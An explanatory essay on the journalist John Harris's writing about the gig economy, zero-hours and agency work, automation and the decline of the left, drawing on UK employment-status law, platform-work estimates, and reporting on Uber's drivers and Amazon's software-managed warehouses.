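# John Harris on the gig economy, platform work and insecure employment

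## Who is John Harris, and what has he written about insecure work?

John Harris is a British journalist who writes a political column for the Guardian and, with the video journalist John Domokos, made the newspaper's series *Anywhere but Westminster*. He has written about insecure work since at least 2014. This includes temporary and agency jobs, contracts with no promised hours, and the gig economy, where people work by the task, usually through an app, with no guarantee of more work. His interest is mainly political. He wants to know what will happen to the Labour Party, and the left in general, as steady, unionised jobs become scarcer.

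### Career and reporting method

Harris started out as a music journalist. He joined *Melody Maker* in 1991, wrote for the *NME* from 1993 and became editor of *Select* in 1995. His first book, *The Last Party* (2003), was a history of Britpop, the British guitar music of the 1990s, and its subtitle mentioned Tony Blair. His second, *So Now Who Do We Vote For?*, was about the 2005 general election.

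The video work began in 2009, when the Guardian sent Harris and Domokos to film the party conferences. Domokos recalled the assignment in an interview with Ros Cranston, a British Film Institute curator, in *The films that anticipated the Brexit vote*. The two men found the usual coverage dull, so they started leaving the conference halls to talk to people outside the security cordon. After a couple of years they were also travelling at other times, to places reporters seldom visited, and in 2014 they named the series. They arrange very little beforehand. For their film about the 2016 referendum on the European Union, they fixed only the starting point, the valleys of south Wales, and then drove across the country interviewing as many passers-by as they could. The whole film consisted of these street interviews, which television news normally trims to a few balanced seconds.

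The method has had mixed results. In *New Times*, a New Statesman article, Harris (2016) described watching Labour canvassers knock on 20 doors in Kidsgrove, a suburb of Stoke-on-Trent, and find one person in favour of staying in the EU. Three weeks later, 70 per cent of Stoke's voters chose to leave. But on the night of the 2017 general election, he and Domokos were in Walsall with plenty of footage of people criticising Jeremy Corbyn, then Labour's leader, when the exit poll showed Labour taking seats from the Conservatives. Domokos told Cranston that they may have picked the wrong places, or that a certain type of person agrees to talk to a camera; the people they had filmed that day were mainly older and lived away from universities. The pair drove to Birmingham that night and found the young Corbyn voters they had missed.

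*Common People* (2016), a hostile post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, had already accused Harris of substituting anecdote for sociology and of letting bad reasoning go unchallenged. The blogger cited two women in Nuneaton who expected Labour to win in 2015 because everyone on benefits would vote for it, and complained that Harris apparently never asked them how the Conservatives ever got elected. The first charge has some force, as Walsall shows. Street interviews are good evidence of how people talk about their work and politics but poor evidence of how many people share a view, so Harris's readers need figures from elsewhere to judge that.

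### The main pieces, by date

- 2014: a Guardian review of *A Precariat Charter* by the economist Guy Standing, who uses "precariat" for people whose work is too irregular to give them a secure income or an occupational identity. In a passage reproduced by BIEN, an international network on basic income, Harris called a basic income, meaning a regular state payment to everyone whether or not they work, Standing's "most compelling suggestion".
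- 15 July 2015: an essay for Prospect magazine, *What Labour's next leader needs to know* (2015), on the centre left's failure to adjust to changes in work and identity, including the Blair and Brown governments' acceptance of insecure and temporary jobs.
- 6 September 2016: "Does the left have a future?", a long Guardian essay that counts the fading of traditional work among the left's gravest problems.
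- 22 September 2016: the New Statesman article, a shorter treatment of the same theme, which urges the left and the unions to support a universal basic income.
- December 2016: a Guardian column on businesses that hire and direct people through software.
- January 2018: a Guardian column on insecure work and the weakness of the left.
- Christmas 2018: a further Guardian column on work under the direction of software.
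- During the Covid-19 pandemic: a report on Amazon.

Harris and Domokos also made a video on the gig economy in Britain. The TEFL Workers' Union, a union for English-language teachers, based a classroom lesson on it, *Labour English*. Other writers, including Owen Jones and Nesrine Malik, wrote several of the Guardian's best-known pieces on Deliveroo and Uber.

### How app work is arranged

A platform is a company whose software matches customers with workers and which takes a share of the price. When someone orders a ride or a meal, the software calculates the price and offers the job to a nearby driver or rider, who can accept or decline it. The company collects the customer's money, keeps its share and passes on the rest. The driver supplies the car, fuel, insurance and phone. Remote freelancing sites such as Upwork also take a share, but give workers more room to set their own rates.

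A gig worker's income depends most on whether they are paid when there are no orders. ReWAGE's *Pay and conditions in gig work*, a briefing by academics who advise on employment policy, reports that time between jobs is generally unpaid in taxi, courier and food delivery work, and that up to a quarter of gig workers earn less than the minimum wage. Unlike a restaurant, which has to pay its waiters until the shift ends even if the dining room is empty, a delivery company owes its riders nothing for time spent waiting for orders unless the law gives them a right to be paid for it.

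Many people earn only small sums through platforms. *Quantitative research with individuals generating income through an intermediary* (2025), a survey commissioned by the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, put average net income from services sold through platforms at £3,880 a year. Respondents estimated their own income in the summer of 2021, after an unusual year.

Zero-hours contracts differ from gig work, although the two are often mentioned together. People on these contracts usually have an identifiable employer and an hourly wage, but they have no guaranteed minimum hours. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consultation on zero hours contracts reforms* (2026) explains that someone can work 40 hours a week for the same employer for years and have no contractual claim to any hours next week. Workers may learn of a shift only on the day. The number of people on these contracts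 reached a record 1.23 million in December 2025, 91,000 more than a year before, according to an analysis of official data reported in GPA's *Record high number of workers on zero-hours contracts* (2026). The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a right to guaranteed hours for those who qualify, but in June 2026 ministers were still consulting on the regulations needed to bring it into effect.

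Agency work involves at least three parties. An agency finds the placement, a client business directs the work, and either the agency or an "umbrella company" pays the wages. In *Employment Status in the UK*, a study for HMRC, Jessop, Swan and colleagues (2025) describe the umbrella company as technically the employer in most cases, even though it neither finds the work nor benefits from it. Agency temps therefore normally receive wages with tax already deducted, while app workers more often have to file a tax return. The UK government is also reviewing the rules for agencies, and opened a consultation on them in February (*Make Work Pay*, 2026).

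These boundaries have started to blur. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, points to shop assistants at the Camden branch of the clothes chain Urban Outfitters who work as self-employed freelancers. They do ordinary shop work under the same legal label as a builder putting up an extension. Many people hired this way must apply again for every shift.

### Employee, worker, self-employed

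Which rights a person has in Britain depends on employment status, and there are three.

| Status | Typical arrangement | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer controls the work, and the person must do it themselves | The full set, including redundancy pay and protection from unfair dismissal, some of it after a qualifying period |
| Worker | More freedom over when and how much to work, but only a limited right to send a substitute | Minimum wage and paid holiday; no redundancy pay or ordinary protection from unfair dismissal |
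| Self-employed | The person runs a business, decides how to do the job, can send someone else and may lose money | Virtually no employment rights |

The descriptions of control and substitution follow a comparison by the TUC (2026). The Employment Rights Act 1996 uses "worker" for the first two rows together, but in everyday use the word means the middle group alone. Lawyers call that group "limb (b) workers" because the Act puts them in the second limb of its definition. Tax has separate tests, so the same person can count as a worker for holiday pay and as self-employed for income tax.

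Tribunals decide whether someone is a worker by looking at how the work is actually done, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled on Uber's drivers in 2021, so a company cannot settle the question by writing "self-employed" in the contract. For their survey, Jessop and colleagues reduced the case law to four features. They asked how far the business controls the work, whether the person is part of the organisation, whether they must do the job personally, and whether they can raise their profit by good management and also risk a loss. The first three point towards worker status, as does having no real chance of profit or loss.

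Those tests are hard to apply. In a sample of 8,767 adults aged 18 to 64, 24 per cent had a job that a short set of screening questions could not classify. After a much longer set, 38 per cent of that group still had no clear status, which the researchers estimate represents between 3.7 and 4.1 million people. A survey is less precise than a tribunal, which would probably find that some of these people are workers. Still, a rider who wants to know whether she is owed holiday pay faces the same four questions, and the answer may depend on a clause about substitutes that she has never used.

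In a consultation that closes on 8 January 2027, ministers propose to make that clause matter less. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Employment status*, a person could count as a worker if the business has significant control over them, even if they have a valid right to send a substitute. In a tribunal, the business would have to prove that the claimant is not a worker. The three categories would remain, and someone who gained worker status would still lack an employee's protection against unfair dismissal.

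### How many people do platform work

There is no official running count of gig economy workers. The Office for National Statistics told the Big Issue that there is no agreed definition of one, so estimates vary.

The most recent academic estimate is by Yuliya Vanzhulova Tavares, a doctoral researcher at Queen Mary University of London, in the Work Foundation's *The face of insecurity*. She used Understanding Society, a large, nationally representative survey, and estimated that 13.2 per cent of economically active people did platform work in 2023, or roughly 4.5 million people in a labour force of about 34 million. But her definition covers anyone whose piece work is assigned, supervised and paid for through software, and four out of five of the people she counted work remotely, in areas like data entry, consultancy and IT. The remaining fifth, about 900,000 people, do local jobs such as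 driving, delivery and cleaning.

That smaller number is quite close to the estimate from HMRC, the tax authority. Interviewers for HMRC rang random telephone numbers in early 2021, reached 4,138 adults, and found that 2 per cent had sold services such as driving, delivery or short-term jobs through a platform in the past year. Two per cent of British adults is about a million people, but the estimate rests on only 71 people in the sample, so it could easily be out by a couple of hundred thousand either way. A later HMRC figure, 1.6 million people in the gig economy by 2022, comes second-hand from an MP's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 15th April 2026*.

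Other counts differ mainly because they cover different periods and use different methods. *The gig economy* (2023), from the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, used the official Labour Force Survey, which asked about the past three months, and found 463,583 people, or 1.4 per cent of the workforce. *The Characteristics* reports that the research institute NatCen asked its panel in the summer of 2017 about the past twelve months and arrived at 2.8 million. The highest of these counts comes from University of Hertfordshire research for the TUC, covered in Computer Weekly's *Gig economy workforce nearly trebles over five years*, which found 4.4 million people in England and Wales working through platforms at least once a week in 2021. According to HRreview, that research used an online survey of 2,201 workers, and people who sign up for online surveys may well be more likely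 than average to do other work online.

About a million is a reasonable working figure for the number of drivers and couriers, the workers most readers picture when they hear "gig economy". How many of them live on the money is much less certain. Tavares found that platform work was the main employment of 62 per cent of those who did it, including remote freelancers. ReWAGE estimates that between 10 and 30 per cent of gig workers treat it as their main source of income, and the HMRC research found that 79 per cent of those selling services through platforms also had other earnings.

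## Why does Harris think insecure work has weakened the left?

Harris thinks Labour and its sister parties in Europe grew out of a working life that millions of people once shared, and that they are losing support as it disappears. His argument does not depend on the number of couriers and minicab drivers, who are a small part of the British workforce. He made the case most fully in "Does the left have a future?", his Guardian essay of September 2016.

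### The argument

Harris named three "grave challenges" to the left, in a passage that From Arse to Elbow quoted the next day. Traditional work is fading, and with it the left's "sacred notion of 'the worker'". The right is leading a revolt against globalisation that appeals to place and belonging. And politics is fragmenting, so that no single party can claim to speak for a majority. Harris attributes much of this fragmentation to changes in the economy.

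Social democracy used to rest on an alliance between the progressive middle class and the unionised part of the working class. Unions were fairly easy to build in big industrial workplaces such as steelworks, where thousands of people worked together on similar terms, often for decades, and so shared the same complaints about pay. Harris wrote in the New Statesman that by 2016 union membership was at an all-time low and heavy industry barely existed.

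The jobs that came afterwards do much less to bring people together. An agency temp may work beside different people every month, and a self-employed courier competes with other couriers for orders. Harris called this an "atomising, quicksilver economy" and thought it had scattered people so thoroughly that political coalitions looked almost impossible. Guy Standing, whose book on the precariat Harris had reviewed in 2014, describes these workers as a class in the making, which implies that they could one day act together, but Harris is gloomier about that in his essay.

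Harris found resentment in place of class loyalty. A woman in north Manchester told him that people with money were voting to stay in the European Union and people without it were voting to leave. He argued that the populist right had taken over the ideas of nationhood and belonging, while Labour's two halves no longer understood each other. The party's comfortable, culturally confident supporters were baffled that many of its traditional working-class voters were turning against it.

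### What the interviews show

In 2013 Harris spoke to two retired men outside a huge Tesco in Merthyr Tydfil, a former iron and coal town in south Wales. One said that in the past "a man wanted to be a working man", and did not want to be inside stacking shelves. Harris thought the two men saw the town's decline as an offence to their basic values. Another man told him he would never vote Labour "because I work". This and the Nuneaton women's remark about people on benefits persuaded Harris that people Labour needed no longer saw it as the "party of work". David Cameron's Conservatives had encouraged this view for years by praising people who worked hard and presenting Labour as the friend of those who did not.

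These quotations are good evidence of Labour's reputation but weaker evidence that insecure work caused it. The man in Merthyr was complaining about shop work, and a supermarket job can be secure, with a contract, regular hours and sick pay. He missed the standing that went with heavy industry. Harris tends to treat this loss and the spread of temporary and freelance jobs as one problem, although a government could fix one without fixing the other.

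From Arse to Elbow accused Harris of nostalgia. The blogger calls the idea of "traditional work" unhistorical, because jobs are always changing and shelf-stacking and factory drudgery were always more typical of working-class employment than rolling steel or hewing coal. Harris can partly answer this, since he does not want the factories back and accuses his own side of nostalgia too. In the New Statesman he found both Jeremy Corbyn and Owen Smith, then rivals for the Labour leadership, far too nostalgic, and in January 2018 he mocked Labour's attachment to the idea that a dependable factory job is "still a byword for emancipation". But he has no reply to the blogger's claim about the past. If most working-class people never worked in a pit or a steelworks, Labour's old majorities must have rested on something besides heavy industry, and the loss of heavy industry cannot explain as much as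 he wants it to.

The blogger also thinks Harris has the politics backwards. Labour's base has broken up and re-formed many times, the blogger argues, and as unions shrink and work gets less secure, the party becomes the main place where workers can still organise. The blogger thinks insecurity is partly why young people joined under Corbyn. Anthony Painter made a milder version of this complaint a year earlier, in Prospect's *Responses to John Harris on Labour* (2015). He accepted that society had become more plural and fragmented, but remarked that social democracy's slow death had been described many times before.

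Elections since 2016 have gone against Harris's bleaker predictions. That year he saw Labour's support sinking towards the mid-20s and thought the party "may very well soon not exist" in its familiar form. Labour won 40 per cent of the vote in 2017 and a large parliamentary majority in 2024, though the majority came from about 34 per cent of the vote, slightly less than the 35.2 per cent that Harris had cited from 2005 as a sign of decline. He had allowed an outside chance that the electoral system would give Labour victory on thin support, which is roughly what happened in 2024.

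LSE's *Self-employed working hours return to pre-Covid levels after five-year slump* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 1,800 self-employed people. Maria Ventura, one of the researchers, reported widespread disaffection with both main parties, which she put down to long-standing economic discontent and a sense that the parties had lost touch. This fits Harris's account quite well, except that the disaffection extends to the Conservatives too.

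### Technology or employers?

Harris blames insecure work more on technology than on employers. He complained in the essay that "supposedly radical elements" too often treat deep technological change as the work of greedy capitalists and right-wing politicians, and demand that somebody reverse it. He seems to think that a strike can beat a mean employer and a new government can repeal a bad law, but neither can uninvent the software that lets a company hire people for ten minutes at a time. On this view, politicians who promise to bring back the old job security are misleading people. From Arse to Elbow pointed out that Harris named nobody who had made the demand he was attacking, and thought his fatalism came close to the free-market view that politics can do nothing about the economy.

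Paul Thompson makes a much fuller case for blaming employers and governments in *Capitalism, Technology and Work* (2020). He criticises advocates of "post-work" politics such as Paul Mason, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who expect machines to take over most jobs and want a basic income to replace wages. Thompson never mentions Harris, but Harris shares enough of their outlook for the criticism to apply.

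Thompson starts from how companies make money. A company will not necessarily buy a machine just because it could do a task. Hotels, warehouses and delivery platforms have low margins and rely on cheap, flexible labour, so robots would be expensive and largely unnecessary. These businesses mostly use technology to schedule workers, track them and make them work harder. Thompson therefore concludes that insecurity and overwork come from "choices by employers and governments", and that talk of unstoppable machines makes those choices harder to see and undo.

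He also objects to the term "platform capitalism", which writers on the left use for an economy in which companies like Uber control the exchange of goods and labour. He thinks it lumps together businesses with little in common. Uber makes money from drivers it hires as contractors and directs through software, while Facebook makes money from advertising based on its users' data. The term also exaggerates how much of the economy such companies account for. When Thompson looked at the world's 50 largest companies by revenue, he found only two technology giants, Apple and Amazon, among banks, oil companies and carmakers.

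I find nothing in Harris's text that answers the main point, which is that an app can send jobs to a driver on an hourly wage as easily as to a self-employed one. The software makes it cheap to hire people by the task, but the company still chooses the contract, within the limits set by law. Harris partly recognises this, since he faulted the Blair and Brown governments in a 2015 Prospect essay for accepting insecure jobs. If those governments could have refused, a later one presumably could too.

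Harris counted self-employment among the signs that traditional work was fading, but its history also complicates his argument. The Nuffield Foundation's *Lack of job opportunities helps drive record rise in solo self-employment* reports that the number of people working for themselves without employees rose from 2.3 million in 2000 to nearly 4 million at the end of 2019. The researchers think part of the recent rise reflects a shortage of ordinary jobs. Robert Blackburn, another of the researchers on the LSE study, likewise attributes rises and falls in self-employment to the state of the labour market.

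Economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) have since calculated, in *New trends in self-employment and top incomes*, that one official series based on tax returns overcounted the self-employed by more than 500,000 a year on average between 2002–03 and 2017–18. With the error removed, growth in self-employment before the 2008 financial crisis looks much slower, and Isaac Delestre of the IFS asks what made it speed up afterwards. The weak job market after the crash is one obvious possible cause. Apps are another, but they don't easily explain why self-employment fell by about 800,000 during the pandemic and has stayed roughly level since, even as ordering dinner through an app became routine.

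Aaron Benanav offers a third explanation in *Automation and the Future of Work*. He agrees with the automation theorists that the world has too little demand for labour, but he blames the slowdown in economic growth since the 1970s, as industries around the world built more capacity than they could use. By this account, Harris is right that workers have lost bargaining power but wrong about the cause.

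### What happened to the forecasts

Warnings about the end of ordinary employment were common when Harris was writing, and several included dates or totals that can now be checked.

In one of the boldest predictions, Brian Rashid wrote in Forbes that half of American workers would be freelancers, at least part of the time, by 2020, as quoted by Alexander in *By 2020, 50% of Americans Are Expected to Be Independent Contractors (Freelancers)*. Official figures show hardly any change. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 7.4 per cent of workers were independent contractors in their only or main job in July 2023, compared with 6.7 per cent in February 1995, before smartphones were common. Adding on-call workers, agency temps and the staff of contract firms brings the total to about 10 per cent in both years.

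Rashid was counting something broader, however. He started from a figure of 53 million American freelancers, and the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that surveys reach such totals by including people with a full-time job and a little freelance income. A teacher who designs a few websites at weekends would count as a freelancer. So even if the forecast had come true, it would not have shown that steady jobs were disappearing. The economists Alan Krueger and Lawrence Katz made a related mistake. Fortune (2019) reported that they had disowned their influential 2015 study of the growth of gig work, saying poor data and the recession had misled them.

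British retail was forecast to lose a third of its jobs by 2025, or about a million of the roughly three million it had in the mid-2010s. In his January Guardian column *What happens when the jobs dry up in the new world?* (2018), Harris quoted Oxford academics with an even starker view, that retail work was "likely to vanish". The sector is certainly shrinking. Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute, puts the combined fall in retail and hospitality jobs over the past year at 140,000, in a comment published by Vigar (2026) in *Labour Market Briefing*. Even if all those losses were in retail, it would take about seven years at that pace to lose a million jobs. One year's figure cannot show what happened over a decade, but shop work has clearly not vanished.

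Work may be getting less secure, which is closer to Harris's original worry. The Work Foundation's *Still in limbo*, published in December 2026, puts the number of people on zero-hours contracts at a record 1.25 million. Wholesale and retail account for 44 per cent of the increase over the past two years, with numbers there up 60 per cent to 122,000. The researchers also asked nine people on these contracts to keep diaries for a week. Joe, a 27-year-old hospitality agency worker, averaged 45 hours a week and spent his breaks watching an app for more shifts. Two of his shifts fell through that week and a third ended early. All nine worried about money, and five felt under pressure to accept shifts in order to get later ones. Nine diaries are too few to show how common this is, and 1.25 million is under 4 per cent of people in work. Still, Joe's week illustrates well what Harris means by an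 atomising economy.

The largest number came from the Bank of England, whose chief economist warned in 2015 that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk from automation. The warning had no deadline, so it cannot strictly be proved wrong. Harris (2018) used a smaller total, with a deadline of 2033, in *Ten million British jobs could be gone in 15 years*. Prospect's *Robotisation* mentions studies whose estimates of the share of British jobs at risk range from 10 to 50 per cent.

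Thompson explains much of the spread between the estimates. In the best-known study, from 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne scored whole occupations and found 47 per cent of American jobs vulnerable to automation, with waiters at 94 per cent. A later study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, assessed the separate tasks within each job and found an average of 9 per cent across 21 countries. A machine can take an order and print a bill, but many people go to a restaurant partly to be served by a person.

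British employment has not collapsed so far. In July to September 2026, 34.62 million people were in work and unemployment was 4.6 per cent, according to the House of Commons Library (2026). The number of employees has risen slowly since 2011, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that traditional work is fading. But the Office for National Statistics (2026) reports that the number of employees on company payrolls, which its statisticians consider the most reliable measure, has generally fallen for two years, to 30.2 million. Smaller firms tell the Office that they may be holding back on hiring because of labour costs.

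The next decade could still differ from the last. Thompson's case rested partly on a 2018 finding that artificial intelligence was "notably absent" from most organisations, which is no longer true.

### His remedies, and whether he changed his mind

Harris reasons that if paid work no longer gives people a steady income or a settled identity, the left should stop basing its whole politics on it. He wanted the left to go beyond the "old gospel of hard graft" and speak to people as "citizens, carers, friends and parents". In the New Statesman he called for a universal basic income and a society that honours much more than paid employment. A courier with a guaranteed monthly payment could afford to turn down a bad job or spend a week looking after a sick parent.

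He also wanted proportional representation, under which parties win seats in line with their share of the vote. Labour could then form alliances instead of seeking a majority that Harris thought it would probably never win again. He accepted that this might split the party, and said "so be it". From Arse to Elbow called the idea naive, noting that proportional representation had divided the German left before the Nazis took power.

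Thompson thinks basic income responds to a crisis that does not exist, since most people still have jobs and most of them value their work, including badly paid care workers. He doubts that voters would support a basic income meant to free people from wage labour altogether. He would rather improve existing jobs through regulation, stronger unions and workers on company boards. He and Harris differ mainly over whether political pressure can still make ordinary jobs secure. If it can, a basic income looks like a very expensive alternative.

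Harris's interviews suggest another difficulty, since a man who refuses to vote Labour "because I work" is unlikely to be won over by a party that offers everyone money whether they work or not. Supporters can reply that a payment to everybody carries less stigma than a benefit for the unemployed, but that alone would not make Labour the "party of work" again.

Harris's emphasis had changed by January 2018, when he called in the Guardian for higher taxes on concentrations of wealth, particularly land and property. He also wanted investment forced into neglected places, and a new line between public services and private business after the collapse of Carillion, a large government contractor. Only "a powerful central state", he wrote, could deal with the worst inequalities. In 2016 he had listed "big-state interventions" among the signs that Labour was living in the past, so he had moved some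 way towards Corbyn's party on this, and he now thought the party had the beginnings of a convincing programme. He had not changed his mind about the cause. In the same column he wrote that automation was gathering pace and driverless transport would arrive soon, and he was more alarmed still in his column on the ten million jobs that spring.

A letter in the Guardian in May 2018 agreed with Harris that the left had no comprehensive answer to automation, and proposed one that relied on paid work. Its signatories wanted the government to expand health, education and elderly care, where machines cannot easily replace people, and to hire workers to insulate the country's 30 million buildings.

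## What does he say about software that directs workers and machines that replace them?

Harris thinks companies that use software to manage workers mean to replace those workers with machines as soon as they can. He made this case about Uber's drivers in 2016 and about Amazon's warehouse staff in 2020.

### Uber's drivers

In December 2016 Uber put a few self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco, each with an employee behind the wheel ready to take over. Harris responded in his Guardian article *With Trump and Uber, the driverless future could turn into a nightmare* (2016). He argued that Uber's treatment of its drivers, which most of its critics complained about, was only a stage, and that the drivers would eventually have no work at all.

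He called the prospect of driverless cars "liberating" and, in places, almost utopian. Cities could reclaim the space they give to parking, and people who cannot drive or find it very hard, including many autistic, older and disabled people, would be able to travel on their own. But he worried about what would happen to people who drive for a living. In the United States he counted 3.5 million truck drivers, 660,000 bus drivers, 330,000 Uber drivers and 233,000 cab drivers, though he thought the last figure looked low. Britain had nearly 300,000 lorry drivers at about that time. He predicted that if those jobs went, the anger would help populists like Donald Trump, who had just won the presidency.

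Harris's figures for the American jobs he was worried about add up to about 4.7 million. Three-quarters of those are in trucking, and about an eighth are in taxis and Uber combined. So even if robotaxis replaced every taxi and Uber driver, most of the jobs would remain, unless driverless trucks followed.

Uber's own project failed. California cancelled the cars' registrations within a week because the company had not applied for a testing permit. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2020 Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another developer, and invested $400 million in that company. Prospect's *The driverless car delusion* had been sceptical from the start. It described Uber's earlier trial in Pittsburgh, where each "driverless" taxi carried a test driver and an engineer in the front seats, and the driver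 had to step in at least four times during one reporter's ride. Carmakers were also too optimistic. Ford promised in 2016 to have fully autonomous taxis in service by 2021, but missed that date.

But driverless taxis did arrive in San Francisco, the city where Uber's trial had collapsed. In August 2023 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city. By the summer of 2025 it was also carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Austin and Atlanta, people order the cars through Uber's app. Uber has therefore ended up close to where Harris said it was heading, though it supplies customers for another company's driverless cars instead of building its own.

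Britain is further behind. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham's biggest priorities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government began accepting applications from companies that want to run self-driving taxis. Ministers promised thousands of jobs and billions of pounds for the economy by 2035. Their press release quoted Uber, Waymo and the British developer Wayve, but no drivers.

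Hyphen also mentions an American study of how self-driving vehicles affect drivers' pay. In the year to July 2025, pay fell substantially for drivers in cities with large numbers of these vehicles, compared with drivers elsewhere. Harris had warned about drivers losing their jobs, but he may have underrated the stage before that, in which they keep working for less. Self-employed drivers have no fixed wage, so a new competitor can cut their income long before it puts them out of work.

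The political prediction is harder to check. Trump won again in 2024, when nearly all American lorries and taxis still had drivers, so populism evidently grew without driverless vehicles. Mass job losses among drivers might still strengthen it.

### "Anna" and the Amazon warehouse

Harris returned to the theme at Christmas 2018, in a Guardian column headlined "Workers' rights? Bosses don't care – soon they'll only need robots". The headline suggests that automation might matter to workers years before any robot arrives, because an employer who expects to abolish a job has little reason to improve it.

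He did much more reporting for *How Amazon became a pandemic giant*, which the Guardian published in November 2020 and the campaign group United for Respect later reposted. Its main source is "Anna", a picker at one of Amazon's most advanced warehouses, in the south of England. She worked four days a week, from 7.15am to 5.45pm, for £10.50 an hour. She stood in a metal enclosure while robots brought her tall fabric shelving units, and a screen showed her which product to take out. She said she had to average 360 items an hour, or about 3,800 a day. Harris mistakenly converts this to one item every 6.7 seconds; 360 an hour is one every ten seconds.

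Anna also described the first months of Covid-19. Amazon took on so many people that workers could not find a free chair in the canteen, and masks became compulsory only in April. In the summer the temperature passed 30C, and she told managers it was very hard to keep up her rate in a mask. Amazon had raised pay by £2 an hour for the pandemic but withdrew the rise in June. Colleagues worried about the virus, she said, but "people are afraid to lose their jobs".

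Amazon replied that it had spent more than $800 million on safety measures in the first half of 2020 and invested millions in air-conditioning. It said it judged performance over a long period, because many things can affect a given hour or day, and that it offered coaching to people who fell short. Harris prints no reply disputing the figure of 360.

Harris watched pickers at another Amazon site, near Manchester airport, and sensed that they might be "mere placeholders for the next generation of robots". He thought their fast, repetitive work prepared the tasks for automation more than it suited human abilities. He cited Amazon's annual competition to design robotic hands as evidence of where the company was heading. Carl Frey, co-author of the 2013 study of American jobs at risk, told him that better robotic hands and better artificial intelligence could automate order-picking, which employs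 a lot of warehouse staff. Frey also thought hard times speed up automation, because people with less money switch to cheaper goods, which companies usually make and sell with more machinery.

Harris reported several attempts to resist Amazon. The GMB, a British union with about 600,000 members, had no right to negotiate with the company but could accompany workers to disciplinary meetings. It also publicised an outbreak of at least 30 Covid cases at the Coventry warehouse. In France, the Sud Commerce union went to court over safety and won an order limiting Amazon to essential goods, and the company responded by closing its six French warehouses for several weeks. Tim Bray, a vice-president in Amazon's cloud computing business, resigned after the company dismissed two employees who had helped set up a meeting between office and warehouse staff. Amazon said the two had repeatedly broken its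 rules.

Bray told Harris that he blamed the structure of the economy more than Amazon. Harris objected that this risked excusing the company, which made so much money that it could easily afford to behave differently. In his 2016 essay Harris had mocked people on the left who blamed greedy capitalists for technological change, but here he made an argument quite close to theirs. Bray answered that governments should pass laws, since it was no use asking Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, to be nicer.

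### How software manages a warehouse

Harris could not show from Anna's account alone how typical she was. Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) provide the best check on it in *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*. They interviewed 22 workers at different kinds of Amazon site in Britain, visited two sites in Manchester, talked to strikers and union organisers on picket lines, and put questions to managers. Twenty-two people out of a reported 75,000 are too few to show how common an experience is, and all the warehouse staff interviewed had permanent contracts, so the sample leaves out those with the least security. But the interviews give a good account of how the system works, and workers mentioned speeds close to Anna's, of 350 to 400 items an hour in some roles.

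Before anyone picks up a parcel, a forecasting system predicts what customers will order, decides which goods to buy and where to store them, and helps determine how many seasonal staff each region hires. Inside a robotic warehouse, other software sends the shelves to fixed workstations. When a worker filling the shelves scans an item, a projector shines a pink light on the compartments where the item must not go. Pickers do the reverse, taking items off the shelves. Workers decide almost nothing about the order or method of their work, and one described working "in automatic mode". Human managers still choose who works in which department, and several interviewees complained of favouritism.

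Each scan also records how fast the person is working. Amazon told a committee of MPs that it sets targets by combining an individual's rate with a rate for the site, based on the average there over the previous four weeks. The workers had never received a clear explanation of this, and some did not know their target. But they knew that a manager might question them if their rate was well below their colleagues'.

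When a target is based on a recent average, working faster can raise the next target. Suppose a site averages 300 items an hour in October, and temporary staff hoping for permanent jobs push that to 330 in November. The next target is then based on a higher average, and it applies to permanent staff too. Several interviewees said they had seen this happen. Amazon told the researchers that it does not set rates by "some faceless algorithms" and that a higher rate simply reflects a better process. That may be true of some increases, but its own formula would also raise the target if people were just working harder.

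The scanner also records time without a scan as idle time, including a trip for water or a late return from a break. One worker said that someone with a bad stomach could easily build up an hour of it in a day. Amazon says it does not use idle time by itself to measure people against their targets, but may look at it when someone's performance drops.

Managers log good and bad performance in ADAPT, the Associate Development and Performance Tracker. Workers said that three negative entries bring a formal warning, which bars them from changing department or warehouse for six months. An Amazon executive, Brian Palmer, acknowledged to MPs that three productivity flags can lead to dismissal. Workers can explain a long pause or appeal against an entry, but they said the outcome depended on which manager or personnel officer handled it. A 2021 investigation carried by the NZ Herald shows that Amazon's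 leaders can also suspend the penalties. Early in the pandemic, the company stopped dismissing American staff for low output. It did not announce this clearly at its New York warehouse, where some people still feared for their jobs while the software tracked every minute of their shifts.

Robots spare pickers a walk of 15 kilometres or more a day, which some interviewees who had moved from older warehouses welcomed. But they also make the work harder. One interviewee said the expected rate had risen from about 70 items an hour to at least 180, and pickers at fixed stations spend ten hours with nobody beside them. Almost everyone interviewed had persistent aches and pains.

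It is less clear whether all this causes more injuries. Harris cited American reporting of an "injury crisis" that was worst at robotic sites. In *At the Fulfilment Centre*, Curling and Gearing quote a Washington Post analysis that found 5.9 serious incidents per 100 full-time workers at American Amazon warehouses in 2020, nearly double the rate at other companies' warehouses. For Britain, they give a GMB count of about a thousand serious injuries and 294 ambulance callouts in the same year. Gearing is a GMB organiser, and the count can't be compared with other employers' figures without the number of hours worked. Amazon says it has 50 per cent fewer injuries than other British retail and logistics businesses. The American comparison is the most useful of these figures because it accounts for Amazon's size.

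### How an app manages a driver

A taxi or delivery app does much the same work with less equipment. Drivers can decline jobs, but they have only a few seconds to decide, and on some apps those who decline too often lose bonuses or priority for later jobs.

The company also sets the pay. It may use a fixed rate for distance and time, or calculate a sum for each job with a formula it keeps private, and it can offer more when orders outnumber drivers. A driver can refuse the sum but cannot bargain over it. The customer then scores the trip out of five, which gives the company a report on every trip without paying a supervisor. If a driver's average drops too low, or the software flags possible fraud, the company can suspend or close the account, which is known as deactivation. Some drivers find out only when they try to log in.

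Amazon pays warehouse staff by the hour and loses money when they stop working, so it records their idle minutes. Apps that don't pay riders for waiting time don't need such a record, because the riders already have a strong reason to hurry.

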